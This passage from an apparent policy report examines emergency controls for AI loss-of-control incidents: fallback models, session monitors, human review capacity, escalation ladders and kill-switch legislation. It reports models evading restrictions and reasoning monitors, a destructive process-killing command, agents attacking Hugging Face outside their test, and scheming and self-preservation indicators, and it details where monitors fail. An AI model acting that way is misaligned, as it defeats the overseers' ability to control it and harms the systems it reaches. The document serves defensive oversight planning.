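The routing also made the model hard for outsiders to assess. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organizations could not fully evaluate it, and that on one benchmark, ProgramBench, the fallback rate was 100%. Fortune (2026) describes a backlash after readers of a 319-page safety document found that Fable 5 would silently downgrade some requests about advanced AI development. Anthropic then promised more transparency. If the switch were hidden in an emergency, a hospital might not know it was using a weaker model and would have no reason to check its answers more carefully.

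OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes monitors that checked for suspicious hacking activity on GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, and sent high-risk traffic to the less capable GPT-5.2. OpenAI first rerouted whole accounts but planned to judge individual requests instead in most cases. The company expected rerouting to involve very little traffic, though it warned that this might affect legitimate work. Affected users could regain access by proving their identity.

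For GPT-5.6, OpenAI runs an extra safety check that delays the answer. A user who doesn't want to wait may be able to retry on GPT-5.6 Luna, a faster and weaker model, but the check never switches models unless the user chooses to. An account with many recent risky requests may face the extra check on every request, whatever the subject, until the risky activity subsides.

These systems show that a company can move conversations to a weaker model partway through, at large scale. They don't amount to safe mode, because the weaker model can keep the same tools and no person approves its actions. They also screen for dangerous subjects, which helps against hostile use, but they might miss an agent that exceeds its permissions during a task like sorting invoices, where no such subject may come up.

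### The return of OpenAI's long-horizon model

OpenAI used a different part of safe mode, without substituting a weaker model, for the internal model that posted its benchmark results to GitHub. It paused access, improved the model and its safeguards, then let staff use it again in a limited way under closer supervision.

The pause followed several incidents in which the model worked around its restrictions. OpenAI concluded that its existing controls, which checked one action at a time, were inadequate for a model that works for hours or days. Each step could look acceptable while the whole sequence led to something nobody would have approved. Human approval has the same problem, since a reviewer with a queue of separate proposals sees only the steps.

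The new monitor checks the whole session for signs that the model is getting around a user's instructions or a security boundary. When it pauses a session, the user decides whether to continue. OpenAI also turned the incidents into new tests. It found that the model was worse at remembering instructions during long tasks, and trained it to remember them better. It also gave users more ways to see what the model had done.

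Before restoring access, OpenAI replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, this time with new safeguards. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehavior than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. In one missed case, the model issued a command that would have ended every process it had permission to end on a machine. The command timed out, so the low severity was partly luck. The replay was also limited because the model did not necessarily attempt the same actions the second time.

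By July 20, 2026, several weeks after access returned, OpenAI had seen no serious attempt to get around the safeguards. It had made the first version deliberately cautious and was adjusting it to interrupt people less often.

This arrangement takes far less staff time than approving every action, because people look only when the monitor raises an alert, but nobody reviews what the monitor misses. The person who answers an alert also has a reason to dismiss it, because they are waiting for the work. In September, OpenAI reported that models in the Astra class could evade monitors of their written reasoning under adversarial conditions, although the evidence came largely from tests in which the model was told to try.

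### How many reviewers it takes

Suppose 30,000 agents each propose one consequential action an hour, and a person needs two minutes to review each one. That makes 60,000 minutes of review every hour, enough to keep 1,000 reviewers fully busy. If N agents each propose a actions an hour and a review takes m minutes, the number of reviewers is

R = N × a × m / 60

A staff of 1,000 reviewers is enough only if they never take a break. If the agents run day and night, and each reviewer works six hours a day, five days a week, the operator has to employ 5,600 people.

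Reviewers who are already working at full capacity also can't keep up on a busy day. If the agents propose 10% more actions than expected, the queue grows by 3,000 an hour. After eight hours, 24,000 actions are waiting, and a new one takes 48 minutes to reach a reviewer. By then the price or the patient's condition may have changed.

An operator in an emergency is more likely to have 50 people who know the work. Together they can review 1,500 actions an hour, or 5% of the total. The operator has to refuse the other 28,500 or stop most of the agents, because if those actions were left waiting for review, the queue would keep growing. Hiring outsiders would shorten the queue, but they would be approving actions they don't understand.

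| Share of the 30,000 hourly actions that needs approval | Reviewers at 2 minutes each | Reviewers at 10 minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| 10% | 100 | 500 |
| 2% | 20 | 100 |

Human review can cost more than running the model. *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, an opinion article in The Business Times by an executive at the database company MongoDB, cites a McKinsey finding about one bank's AI customer-service agent. Human oversight made up 70% to 75% of the agent's variable running costs, while the model's tokens made up 20% to 25%. A weaker model may be cheaper to run, but if it makes more mistakes, people will spend longer on each review.

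### How often reviewers catch a dangerous action

The staffing calculation assumes that two minutes of a person's attention will stop a bad action. The largest test of this comes from Anthropic, whose coding agent, Claude Code, traditionally asked permission before running commands or changing files. Researchers gave 1,053 paid testers a coding session and replaced one routine request with a dangerous command. According to the vendor blog Hyrax, which relays Anthropic's figures, 143 of the testers (13.6%) stopped it. Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. A reviewer who handles one proposal every two minutes reaches 50 in an hour and 40 minutes.

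If one in 1,000 of the 30,000 hourly actions is dangerous, there are 30 dangerous actions an hour. The 1,000 reviewers would stop 13.6% of them, or about four an hour, falling to one or two once the reviewers were tired.

An automated classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%, and did no worse in long sessions. Anthropic had an interest in the result because it was about to make this classifier, called auto mode, the default for many customers. Paid testers may also take less care than people protecting their own files. The newsletter Resilient Cyber cites earlier figures from Anthropic in which auto mode missed 17% of real cases where the agent had gone too far, and notes that Anthropic called it "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure".

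Customers approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Most requests are probably harmless, so that figure alone is weak evidence of careless review. Combined with the experiment, it suggests that people stop paying close attention to what they approve, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue.

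People with more time to review do better, though still not well. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people each complete six short Python tasks with a coding agent. In two of the six, the agent's code contained a defect that the supplied checks missed, and the instructions had warned that passing the checks didn't guarantee correct code. Participants fixed the defect in 28 of 71 cases, or 39%. In 79% of the failures, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5, so asking reviewers whether they were sure would have missed most of the bad approvals.

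Time on the task was a better predictor of whether participants resolved the defect. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they resolved it and 5.8 minutes where they missed it. Some of the extra time may have gone into repairing the code after they noticed the problem, so ten minutes of review wouldn't necessarily produce the same success rate. Beginners resolved about 17% of the defects and advanced programmers 57%, but there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers.

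A better display may not solve the problem. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people, of an agent that uses a web browser. In the first, the person and the agent together got the wrong answer in ten of 12 attempts to compare the cost of aquarium passes. The researchers then tried several ways of presenting the agent's work and used what they learned to build a new interface. People found errors faster with it, but their overall accuracy did not meaningfully improve, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right.

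None of these studies tested reviewers in an emergency, when they would know something had gone wrong and might take more care. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) criticizes the field for relying mostly on indirect measures and controlled studies of artificial tasks. The results are still poor enough that an operator shouldn't assume its own reviewers do better unless it has measured their performance.

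### Keeping approval from becoming a formality

Critics of human approval argue that a person who clicks "accept" all day provides little protection. Business Today's *The most underrated AI investment* describes how this can happen without anyone intending it, when a team that used to review 50 decisions a day has to review 500. Reviewers also relax as a system becomes more accurate, and automation removes the junior jobs in which people learned to spot mistakes. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that checking an agent's outputs can't reliably catch its errors, and that people need to supervise it while it works.

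The most promising response is to ask people for fewer approvals. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes, compared with 3% of its individual requests. Hyrax infers that they read the plans and approve the individual requests without reading them, though people may also reject a plan because they prefer another approach. In safe mode, a person could approve a plan to pay 40 listed claims, and ordinary code could then block any payment that isn't on the list. The Business Times article suggests reserving human judgment for cases such as a large transfer to a new recipient, and letting an agent assemble documents on its own. If only 2% of the 30,000 actions need approval, 100 reviewers can spend ten minutes on each.

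Experienced users seem to move in this direction on their own. According to The Decoder's report on an Anthropic study, new users of Claude Code let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with roughly 750 sessions do so in more than 40%. But the experienced users interrupt the agent more often, at about 9% of steps compared with 5%. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to intervening when something goes wrong. That works for mistakes a person can see and undo in time, but not for an instant payment.

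For reversible actions, the operator can let the agent proceed and have people inspect a random sample afterward. If 300 randomly chosen actions include no bad ones, the operator can be 95% confident that the true rate of bad actions is below 1%. Sampling can show that a weaker model is performing badly, but it won't stop a particular action. At 30,000 actions an hour, a 1% rate would still mean 300 bad actions every hour.

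Operators can measure the reviewers' catch rate in a similar way, by planting fake dangerous proposals in the queue and counting how many they stop. This may also keep reviewers alert, though the effect could be brief. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants resolved 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a task with an obvious failure. Participants in a second group, who had a faultless task in between, resolved one of 11. That group had six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain.

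Reviewers also need evidence that doesn't come from the agent. In the browser study, one participant believed an entry in the agent's log that it had added three items to a shopping cart, although the cart contained two. A reviewer in safe mode should see the actual cart, bank record or changed file next to the agent's explanation. *A human in the loop depends on what the human is shown* (Neely, 2026) makes this argument after a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, in which a human reviewer stopped an agent from slipping malicious code into a public software project. The institute said that in several cases the outcome had depended on human vigilance rather than on a reliable technical barrier.

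An automated check can provide that barrier. If a classifier stops 89% of the 30 dangerous actions each hour, about 3.3 get past it. Human reviewers who independently stop 13.6% of those would reduce the number to about 2.9, a small gain for the price of 1,000 salaries. It makes more sense for the classifier to block the clear cases and pass only the uncertain ones to people. However, if the developer suspects concealed misalignment, a classifier built from the same family of models may be misaligned too. People are then a more independent check, though the model can still try to persuade them.

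### Restarting in safe mode

After a full halt, a network isolation or a mass revocation, returning directly to normal operation tests the whole repair at once. Safe mode lets the operator restore the most necessary work first, with permissions that limit the damage if the repair has failed. OpenAI's limited return of the long-horizon model followed this logic. Its training restart on August 28 followed it more loosely. According to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*, one large run resumed while some smaller ones stayed paused.

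The insurer might begin with ten agents that can only read and summarize, after clearing their memories of anything recorded during the incident and removing old tasks from the queue. If a sample of their summaries is sound, it could let them propose letters, and later payments, for approval. Adding one permission at a time makes a new problem easier to trace. The old model and credentials have to stay inaccessible to the agents throughout, because a harness that switches models when one is slow may otherwise bring the suspect model back.

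Safe mode can also be the fallback that O'Brien and colleagues want developers to arrange with customers in advance, but only if customers have tried it. Otherwise, a hospital might discover during an emergency that the weaker model can't read its scanned forms.

Restarting a system in safe mode is a poor choice if it still runs a model that may have hidden goals. Gruetzemacher puts human checkpoints among the mildest measures, for accidental loss of control, and warns that a contained adversarial system may use deception or persuasion to resist removal. Submitting proposals for approval gives such a system regular chances to persuade the people who can approve them. Replacing it with a model too weak to plan in this way reduces the risk. Human checkpoints are better suited to a cascade, because waiting for approval slows the agents enough for someone to notice the loop, provided the reviewers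 can see more than their own agent's proposals.

The number of reviewers also limits how fast the operator can restart its agents. With 50 qualified people and ten minutes for each decision, the operator can approve 300 actions an hour. If every action needs approval, it can bring back 300 of its 30,000 agents.

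## Alert levels and escalation ladders

An escalation ladder is an ordered set of measures, with rules set in advance for moving to a stronger or weaker one. For example, an operator that plans to restore agents a few hundred at a time must first decide what conditions have to be met before each new group returns. In 2025, Somani and colleagues found that AI companies' safety frameworks had no consistent approach to escalation and no clear thresholds for when a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response.

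### What a ladder has to specify

The company with 700 purchasing agents, from the earlier example of mass revocation, might write down this ladder:

| Level | Trigger | Measure | Who can impose it | Evidence for stepping down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One agent opens a file outside its task | Throttle that agent | Monitoring software | Someone has read the log and found a harmless cause |
| 2 | Three agents do so within an hour | Revoke all 700 agents' access to the files | The engineer on call | The team has found the cause, and the agents no longer do it in a closed test |
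| 3 | An agent gets around a revocation | Isolate the agents' machines from the network | The head of security | A test team has tried to get out and failed |
| 4 | An agent tries to copy itself elsewhere | Full halt | The chief executive or a deputy | Outside reviewers have checked the repair |

A good trigger is something that people or software can count. "Suspicious behavior" is a poor trigger because two engineers could disagree about it. Stronger measures need approval from more senior people, which takes time, so the ladder also needs a default for when nobody answers. For example, an engineer might be allowed to isolate the machines if the head of security hasn't replied within 15 minutes. The company should also be able to skip levels, such as throttling when the first sign of trouble is an agent copying itself.

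The rules for stepping down are harder to write because a measure can hide the sign that triggered it. Once the company has revoked access to the files, no agent can open them, so a week without violations is weak evidence that the cause is gone. The company needs evidence from another source, such as a closed test that restores the agents' old permissions.

If a fluctuating number triggers a measure, the threshold for lifting the measure should be lower than the threshold for imposing it. Suppose a throttle starts when 3% of the agents' requests are outside their task and stops when the share falls below 3%. If the share hovers around 3%, the throttle would switch on and off repeatedly. The company could avoid this by lifting the throttle only after the share has stayed below 1% for 24 hours.

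### A scale for the evidence

Some published scales rate the level of concern but don't specify what to switch off. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), written for the think tank Institute for Security and Technology, proposes one based on a method that intelligence agencies use to warn of coming threats. The scale tracks seven indicators: scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preserving behavior, unauthorized acquisition of resources, drift in a model's behavior over time, and goal misgeneralization, in which a model competently pursues a goal that only looked like the intended one during training.

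Above a baseline of 0 there are five warning levels:

- Level 1: the indicators appear only in research or controlled evaluations.
- Level 2: there are isolated incidents in systems that people actually use, or several research findings point to the same indicator.
- Level 3: incidents follow a consistent pattern across different uses, or two indicators occur together.
- Level 4: incidents are widespread, three or more indicators appear in one case, a system conceals its strategy, or there is measurable harm.
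- Level 5: the means of control are fundamentally compromised, corrections don't work, and there is harm on a large scale.

The lower levels grade the evidence, and harm becomes a criterion only near the top. The levels don't specify emergency measures, so a company that accepts a Level 3 warning still has to decide what to do. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues warn that by Level 4 the systems may already be in use at scale, which is a reason to attach measures to the levels below it.

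They take no position on which level applies today, but they report that all seven indicators have already appeared, in settings that include production systems. By their own definitions, this suggests at least Level 2. A return to Level 0 seems practically impossible, because Level 0 requires that nobody has observed the indicators, even in research. Operators can't use a scale that adds up evidence this way to decide when to lift a restriction.

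A single incident is also hard to place on the scale. The attack on Hugging Face combined several indicators and did measurable harm, which fits Level 4, but it began in a controlled evaluation, which points to Level 1.

### Tiers for dangerous capabilities

AI companies' own policies usually grade what a model could do, before it has done any harm. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, recommend that China require such policies. An earlier version was titled *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk*, but its tiers deal mostly with prevention. The developer names a dangerous capability, such as helping to build a biological weapon, tests for it at set intervals, and commits to particular safeguards if a model has it. At a moderate level these might be stricter filters or limits on access, and at a higher level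 a pause in deployment. Zhang and colleagues compare this to building codes that prevent fires, as opposed to fire escapes.

The Shanghai AI Laboratory and the social enterprise Concordia AI published a framework of this type in 2025. Under it, a model that approaches a "yellow line" needs more protection and oversight before work continues. Crossing a "red line" can lead to restrictions on further development or release.

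Stepping down works differently for AI because a model doesn't normally lose a dangerous skill. It stays in its tier, and the developer can relax a restriction only by showing that other safeguards have improved.

The policies are also mostly promises. Of the 20 companies that committed at the 2024 Seoul summit to publish one, eight had not done so, according to Zhang and colleagues. Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development without adequate safeguards in February 2026. The policy director of METR worried that giving up "binary thresholds" could have a "frog-boiling effect", in which the danger grows gradually and no single moment forces anyone to act.

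China also has guidelines for incidents already under way. They sort incidents involving generative AI services into ten categories and four severity levels, and set out responses from preparation to recovery.

### Gruetzemacher's severity classes

Gruetzemacher grades the response. The class of an incident depends on how much critical infrastructure it would be worth restricting to stop it.

| Class | Infrastructure restricted | Measures against an adversarial AI | Measures for an accident |
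|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | At most one facility | More monitoring, targeted isolation, AI tools that counter the rogue system | Automatic kill switches, sandboxing, human checkpoints |
| 1 | Computing clusters, cloud regions or networks | Network segmentation or shutdown, denial of computing power, an international response | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, national network segmentation, emergency limits on computing power |
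| 2 | Power and production on a wide scale | Shutdown of critical infrastructure, despite catastrophic side effects | Simultaneous shutdowns in several countries |

Most measures in earlier sections, such as throttling one service or revoking a company's agents, belong in Class 0. The classes therefore don't help an operator choose among these measures, and a company needs its own finer ladder, like the one above. The classes are more useful to governments, which have to decide who may authorize restrictions beyond one company. Gruetzemacher wants each step to require approval at a higher level, with Class 2 reserved for the highest political authority.

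Gruetzemacher also proposes escalating to a class of measures only when the harm to society is roughly as large as the damage those measures would do. If cutting off a cloud region would cost $500 million, the harm should reach about that amount first.

This rule can act too late if an operator applies it only to damage already done. Suppose the damage starts at $1 million and doubles every hour. It passes $500 million after about nine hours. If the region then takes two more hours to isolate, the total has reached about $2 billion. It makes more sense to compare the cost of the measure with the damage it would prevent. If C is that cost, L is the loss the measure would avert in a real emergency, and p is the probability that the emergency is real, the operator should act when

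p × L > C

With a cost of $500 million and a preventable loss of $10 billion, any probability above 5% is enough. Estimates of p and L would be very rough during an emergency, but so would any estimate of the total damage so far.

### From one data center to many

Gruetzemacher thinks that if restricting one data center isn't enough, the next step is probably to restrict many. An incident too big for one facility is likely to involve many agents acting together, or copies running in many places, so cutting off two or three data centers probably wouldn't be enough.

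This is a judgment about likely incidents, made without data, and there are exceptions. If a company runs a faulty model in only four data centers and knows where they are, it can stop the model there without affecting anything else. A ladder can therefore have a step between one building and a whole network, defined by where a particular model runs. That step is unavailable if copies are running in unknown places.

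If Gruetzemacher is right, governments have to prepare wider restrictions while an incident still seems local, because there may be no intermediate stage in which to organize them. A sensible rule might be to alert the people who can authorize a network restriction at the first sign of agents coordinating between sites, even if they don't impose one yet. Waiting until a second data center is affected could leave them with dozens to deal with.

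### The measures in the AI Kill Switch Act

In the United States, the AI Kill Switch Act would give the Secretary of Homeland Security some of this authority. The U.S. Congress bill treats different measures differently:

| Measure | Companies must be able to do it | The Secretary must consider requiring it | Named for emergency orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shutting the system down | Yes | Yes | Yes |
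| Stopping inference | Yes | As part of suspending the system | Yes |
| Ending or suspending users' access | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Throttling | No | Yes | No |
| Disabling one capability | No | Yes | No |
| Moving work to a backup or an earlier version | No | Yes | No |
| Pausing training, revoking agents' credentials or isolating a data center | No | No | No |

The bill thus requires the Secretary only to consider a "graduated deployment-corrections framework" when writing rules, and the Secretary could reject it and still comply. If so, a company would need only the ability to suspend access, stop inference or shut the system down. The Secretary would also have to weigh the risk of a measure disrupting critical infrastructure.

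The two parts of the bill also have different triggers. The graduated framework would apply when there is evidence of a credible risk, while an emergency order requires a finding that a covered incident "has occurred". A covered incident can be a system sabotaging an instruction to shut down, hiding its actions from a monitor, or pursuing a goal its developer did not intend. The only type that requires harm is unintended conduct that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage.

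An order must be proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident. According to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, the Secretary could order "a slow down or shutdown". Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* likewise describes orders that begin by reducing a system's computing power. The bill's list of emergency actions doesn't mention slowing a system down or reducing its computing power, but the list begins with "may include", so the Secretary could probably order either. In practice, a company might not have built a way to throttle its system, because no rule had required one.

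A company that receives an order must carry it out, preserve the weights and operating records, tell its users as far as practicable, and confirm that it has complied, which the government then checks. The company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order stays in force in the meantime. If the Secretary doesn't decide within five days, the request is denied. The company can also seek review in a federal appeals court within 60 days. The bill sets no expiry date for an order and no test for lifting one, so there is no rule for moving back down the ladder.

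### Incidents that begin in a test

Lieu's office claims that the bill addresses the problems behind the Hugging Face incident and the suspension of Fable 5, but the bill's text gives reason to doubt both claims.

A covered incident has to happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". This exclusion makes sense because researchers deliberately test whether models resist shutdown, and without the exclusion, each test in which a model resisted could count as an emergency. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking part in a test, and Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) leaves open whether the bill would cover such an incident.

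The attack doesn't count if the answer depends on the start of the run, but it probably does if the answer depends on where the harm occurred, since Hugging Face's servers were not part of the test. The bill's definition of red-teaming supports the second view because it requires a controlled environment, and the agents had left theirs. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", and a company's lawyers could argue that an evaluation still counts as structured testing after it goes wrong. Congress could remove the doubt by including any conduct that affects systems outside the test. OpenAI's breach of September 20 would not raise this problem because the bill doesn't exclude training.

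The bill might not cover an unreleased model. It applies to systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, and the company must also offer "such technology" to others and have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. OpenAI could meet these conditions with its released models, but the research model that led the attack had no customers and no revenue. If the conditions apply to each model separately, even a new commercial model might not be covered. Fable 5, for example, came out in June 2026, so it had earned nothing in 2025. The Secretary would have to update these definitions by rule within 90 days of the bill becoming law, and could close this gap then.

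Another reason the bill fits the Fable 5 case poorly is that the government feared what people might do with the model, while most incidents on the bill's list involve an AI system acting against its developer's wishes. Hostile use would generally qualify only after it had caused the required deaths or damage, so the bill would have given the government no clear basis for the June order.

### Objections and current status

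The draft of the AI Kill Switch Act on Lieu's website is dated July 13, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the break-in. That timing doesn't support the concern, reported in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), that the bill is a knee-jerk reaction to one incident.

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, raises better objections in the same article. He thinks it "very unlikely" that the government could use such a law immediately to stop a cyber intrusion. His doubt is reasonable, since the Secretary must first determine that an incident has occurred and consult two other officials, and companies have 15 days to report one. However, the duty to build a working shutdown would help even if the government never issued an order. Thierer also expects companies to do only the legal minimum. This concern is reasonable too, because a company could comply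 with the bill without being able to throttle a model or roll it back.

The official record of the U.S. Congress lists the bill as H.R. 9917, introduced on July 23, 2026. According to Broadband Breakfast, it was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November, and Lieu wanted it passed before the session ended on January 3. If it didn't pass by then, he would have to reintroduce it, but Democrats would hold the House majority and he would be in the party's leadership.

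The FRONTIER Act, a rival bill, would go further in some respects. It would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The power would cover unreleased models, and the Secretary could use it before any incident occurred. Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) reports that one of the bill's two main sponsors was rewriting it in November and that the other had not agreed to the changes.

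### The EU AI Act

EU law already provides graded powers. Under Article 93 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can ask the provider of a general-purpose model to comply with its ordinary duties, to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Withdrawal stops further supply, while a recall also requires the provider to take back, take out of service or disable the systems customers already have. Neither measure would do much about model weights that people have already downloaded.

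The Commission can begin with a structured dialogue. If the provider offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make that commitment binding and close the matter. This gives companies a way to stop the escalation early, which the American bill lacks. But the Act doesn't attach a measurable trigger to each step. The Commission can request that a provider reduce a risk only after an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern. This procedure is better suited to months-long disputes than to an attack that unfolds within hours.

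The EU's voluntary code of practice for these models comes closer to an alert system. According to Zhang and colleagues, companies have two days to report serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. California requires a report within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A regulator can't respond to an incident it hasn't heard about, so the 15 days the AI Kill Switch Act allows for reporting could delay an emergency order more than the rest of the Act's procedure.

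### Stock-market halts

Gruetzemacher cites stock exchanges and power grids as models for automatic cut-offs. Both have ladders with numerical triggers and a record of using them.

American exchanges stop trading in all shares for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again if the fall reaches 13%. At 20% they close for the day. The first two halts don't apply in the last 35 minutes of normal trading. Nobody has to decide whether the fall is justified, so the halt begins at once. It also ends at a set time, whatever traders have learned by then. A fixed end time suits a panic, which may fade during a pause, but it would be a poor way to end the isolation of a misbehaving AI.

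A known threshold can also cause the rush it is supposed to prevent. Traders who fear they will soon be unable to sell may sell early, which pushes the price toward the threshold. Economists call this the magnet effect. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) derives it from a mathematical model in which prices become more volatile as they approach the threshold.

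China's experience in January 2016 is consistent with the theory. Its new rules stopped trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed the market after a 7% fall. On January 4 and 7, the market reached the 7% threshold within minutes of reopening. The regulator suspended the system after four trading days. In the United States, by contrast, the market triggered the 7% halt on four days in March 2020 but never fell as far as 13%.

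This evidence doesn't show how strong the magnet effect is, because nobody knows how far prices would have fallen without the halts. But the Chinese thresholds were only two percentage points apart, compared with six for the first two American ones, so once the Chinese market reopened, traders had good reason to think the next halt was close.

An AI service could have a similar problem if customers know that heavy use will trigger a throttle. They might submit next week's work today and so trigger it themselves. Leaving a wide gap between levels would help. Guaranteeing each customer a minimum amount of service at the next level would also help, because people who expect to keep some access have less reason to hurry.

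### Power-grid alerts

Electricity companies in North America use three emergency levels. At the first, the grid operator has all its available power plants in use. At the second, it asks customers to use less power and calls for cuts from those who have agreed to make them. At the third, it is cutting customers off or is about to. Each level describes both the state of the grid and the response, so when the operator announces level 2, everyone knows what to do.

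An emergency can move through the levels too quickly for people to use them. During a winter storm on February 15, 2021, the Texas grid operator ERCOT declared level 1 at 12:15 a.m., level 2 at 1:07 and level 3 at 1:20, so it had only 13 minutes at level 2 before it had to start cutting off customers' power. Soon afterward, the grid's frequency fell so low that power plants would have begun to disconnect themselves after nine minutes, and it stayed there for more than four.

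Grids also have an automatic ladder for emergencies that move too fast for operators. If the frequency drops below set values, relays disconnect blocks of customers without human approval. An AI company could similarly let software impose the first restrictions while people decide whether to impose wider ones. Choosing the trigger would be harder, though, because no single measurement shows how close an AI system is to failure the way frequency does for a grid.

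ERCOT stopped ordering blackouts late on February 17 but kept its highest alert in force until February 19, in case the recovery failed. An AI operator could likewise restore its agents' permissions but keep the extra staff on duty, with standing approval to revoke those permissions again.

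## How much disruption each measure causes

Before moving to a stronger measure, an operator needs a rough estimate of how much disruption it will cause. That disruption is C in the rule that an operator should act when p × L > C.

### A formula for the cost

C = N × D × T × (1 − S) + R

- N is the number of users the measure affects.
- D is their dependence, meaning the value of the work each of them loses per hour without a substitute.
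- T is the length of the measure in hours.
- S is the share of the lost work that users replace, by hand or with another system.
- R is the one-time cost of restarting, such as checking half-finished tasks and clearing the backlog.

Suppose a measure cuts off 100 law offices from AI for ten hours. Each office normally uses AI for $200 of work an hour, and its staff can do a quarter of that work by hand. The offices lose 100 × $200 × 10 × 0.75 = $150,000, plus the cost of restarting.

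An average value of D can hide the harm to the users who would suffer most. If 999 customers each lose $50 an hour and the thousandth is an ambulance service that can't dispatch its crews, the average barely reflects the danger. It is better to apply the formula to each group of users separately and to assess risks to life separately from financial losses.

D and S also change over time. A company with a day's supply of finished work may lose little on the first day of a halt and a lot on the third. Another company may have found a substitute by then.

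### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

On April 1, 2023, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns, and the service returned in late April. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) estimates the sudden ban's effect on programmers. It follows more than 8,000 professional GitHub users in Italy, Austria and France, and compares the change in Italy with that in the other two countries. This removes the effect of anything that influenced programmers in all three countries that week.

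In the first two business days of the ban, Italian programmers who belonged to a company or other organization became about 50% less likely to release a version of their software. Their daily chance of a release fell from about 2.4% to 1.2%, but the difference disappeared after those two days. The ban had no clear effect on their other activity, or on programmers who listed no organization.

The larger study that replaced this one, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), compared over 36,000 users in Italy, Austria, France and Spain across the four working days before the ban and the four after it. Italian output did not change significantly overall, although programmers resolved fewer of the bugs and requests on their lists. Less experienced users were about 10% more likely to produce something in the first two business days, possibly because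 ChatGPT's wrong answers had been slowing them down, but this effect then shrank.

The 50% figure is a poor guide to how much disruption a halt would cause today. The ban removed one chatbot but left others available, along with GitHub Copilot, a tool made for writing code. It also came before agents were widely used, when most programmers could still do the whole job themselves. A company whose agents now write, test and install its software would probably depend on them much more than those programmers depended on the chatbot.

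Other professions may have lost more even in 2023. *The impact of generative AI on information processing* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) found that financial analysts in Italy issued fewer earnings forecasts during the ban than foreign analysts covering the same companies, and that forecasts became less accurate. The effects were stronger among analysts whose earlier reports showed more signs of AI use.

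### What happens during outages

Accidental outages show what people lose when an AI service stops for a few hours. Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2025) found in *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?* that stock trading fell significantly while ChatGPT was down. Singapore Management University, where Cheng teaches, reports that the fall was about 6% on the New York Stock Exchange during eight major outages between February and August 2023.

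*AIDA* (Wu, 2026), a registry of AI outages, lists 709 that occurred at 17 AI companies between January 2025 and October 2026 and affected software developers. Each lasted between one and 24 hours, and the average was about 3.6 hours. At least one of the companies had such an outage during roughly 14% of all hours in the main study period.

Wu compared these outages with activity on Ethereum, a public blockchain that records both new trading programs and the trades they make. After an eight-hour outage at Anthropic or OpenAI, the number of accounts releasing a new trading program fell to 67% of its usual level that day and 66% two days later. It rose above normal on the third day, though possibly by chance. Over the four days, releases fell by about 15%, with a margin of error from almost no change to a 31% drop.

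The trading programs already in use mostly ran as usual, because they don't need to consult a language model for each trade. One rarer type of trade declined during outages, for reasons Wu could not establish. A halt may therefore stop software development immediately but affect running software only when it needs an update. It would disrupt a company far more if the company's software calls the model at every step.

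Wu also cites research on customer-support staff who had become faster with an AI assistant and stayed faster when it failed, apparently because they had learned from it. A company that has replaced such staff with agents has lost this protection.

### OpenAI's outages of July 2026

The Next Web's *OpenAI hit by another outage as ChatGPT, Codex, and APIs stumble together* (2026) counted four incidents at OpenAI in the four days to July 25, and about 166 over roughly nine months. By then, 10 million people a week were using OpenAI's agent products, so an outage could interrupt agents' tasks as well as conversations.

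The longest of the July outages lasted six hours and 42 minutes. OpenAI (2026) traces it to an infrastructure provider that removed network routes by mistake on July 23. The provider reconnected the affected region by about 11:26 a.m., but its automatic defenses against malicious traffic then blocked legitimate requests in other regions. Full recovery took another three hours. Like the AWS outage of 2025, this outage shows why an estimate of T should include recovery time.

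Two days later, engineers ended a shorter outage by undoing a faulty configuration change. According to OpenAI, an automated system reapplied the change about an hour and a half later, which caused a second outage.

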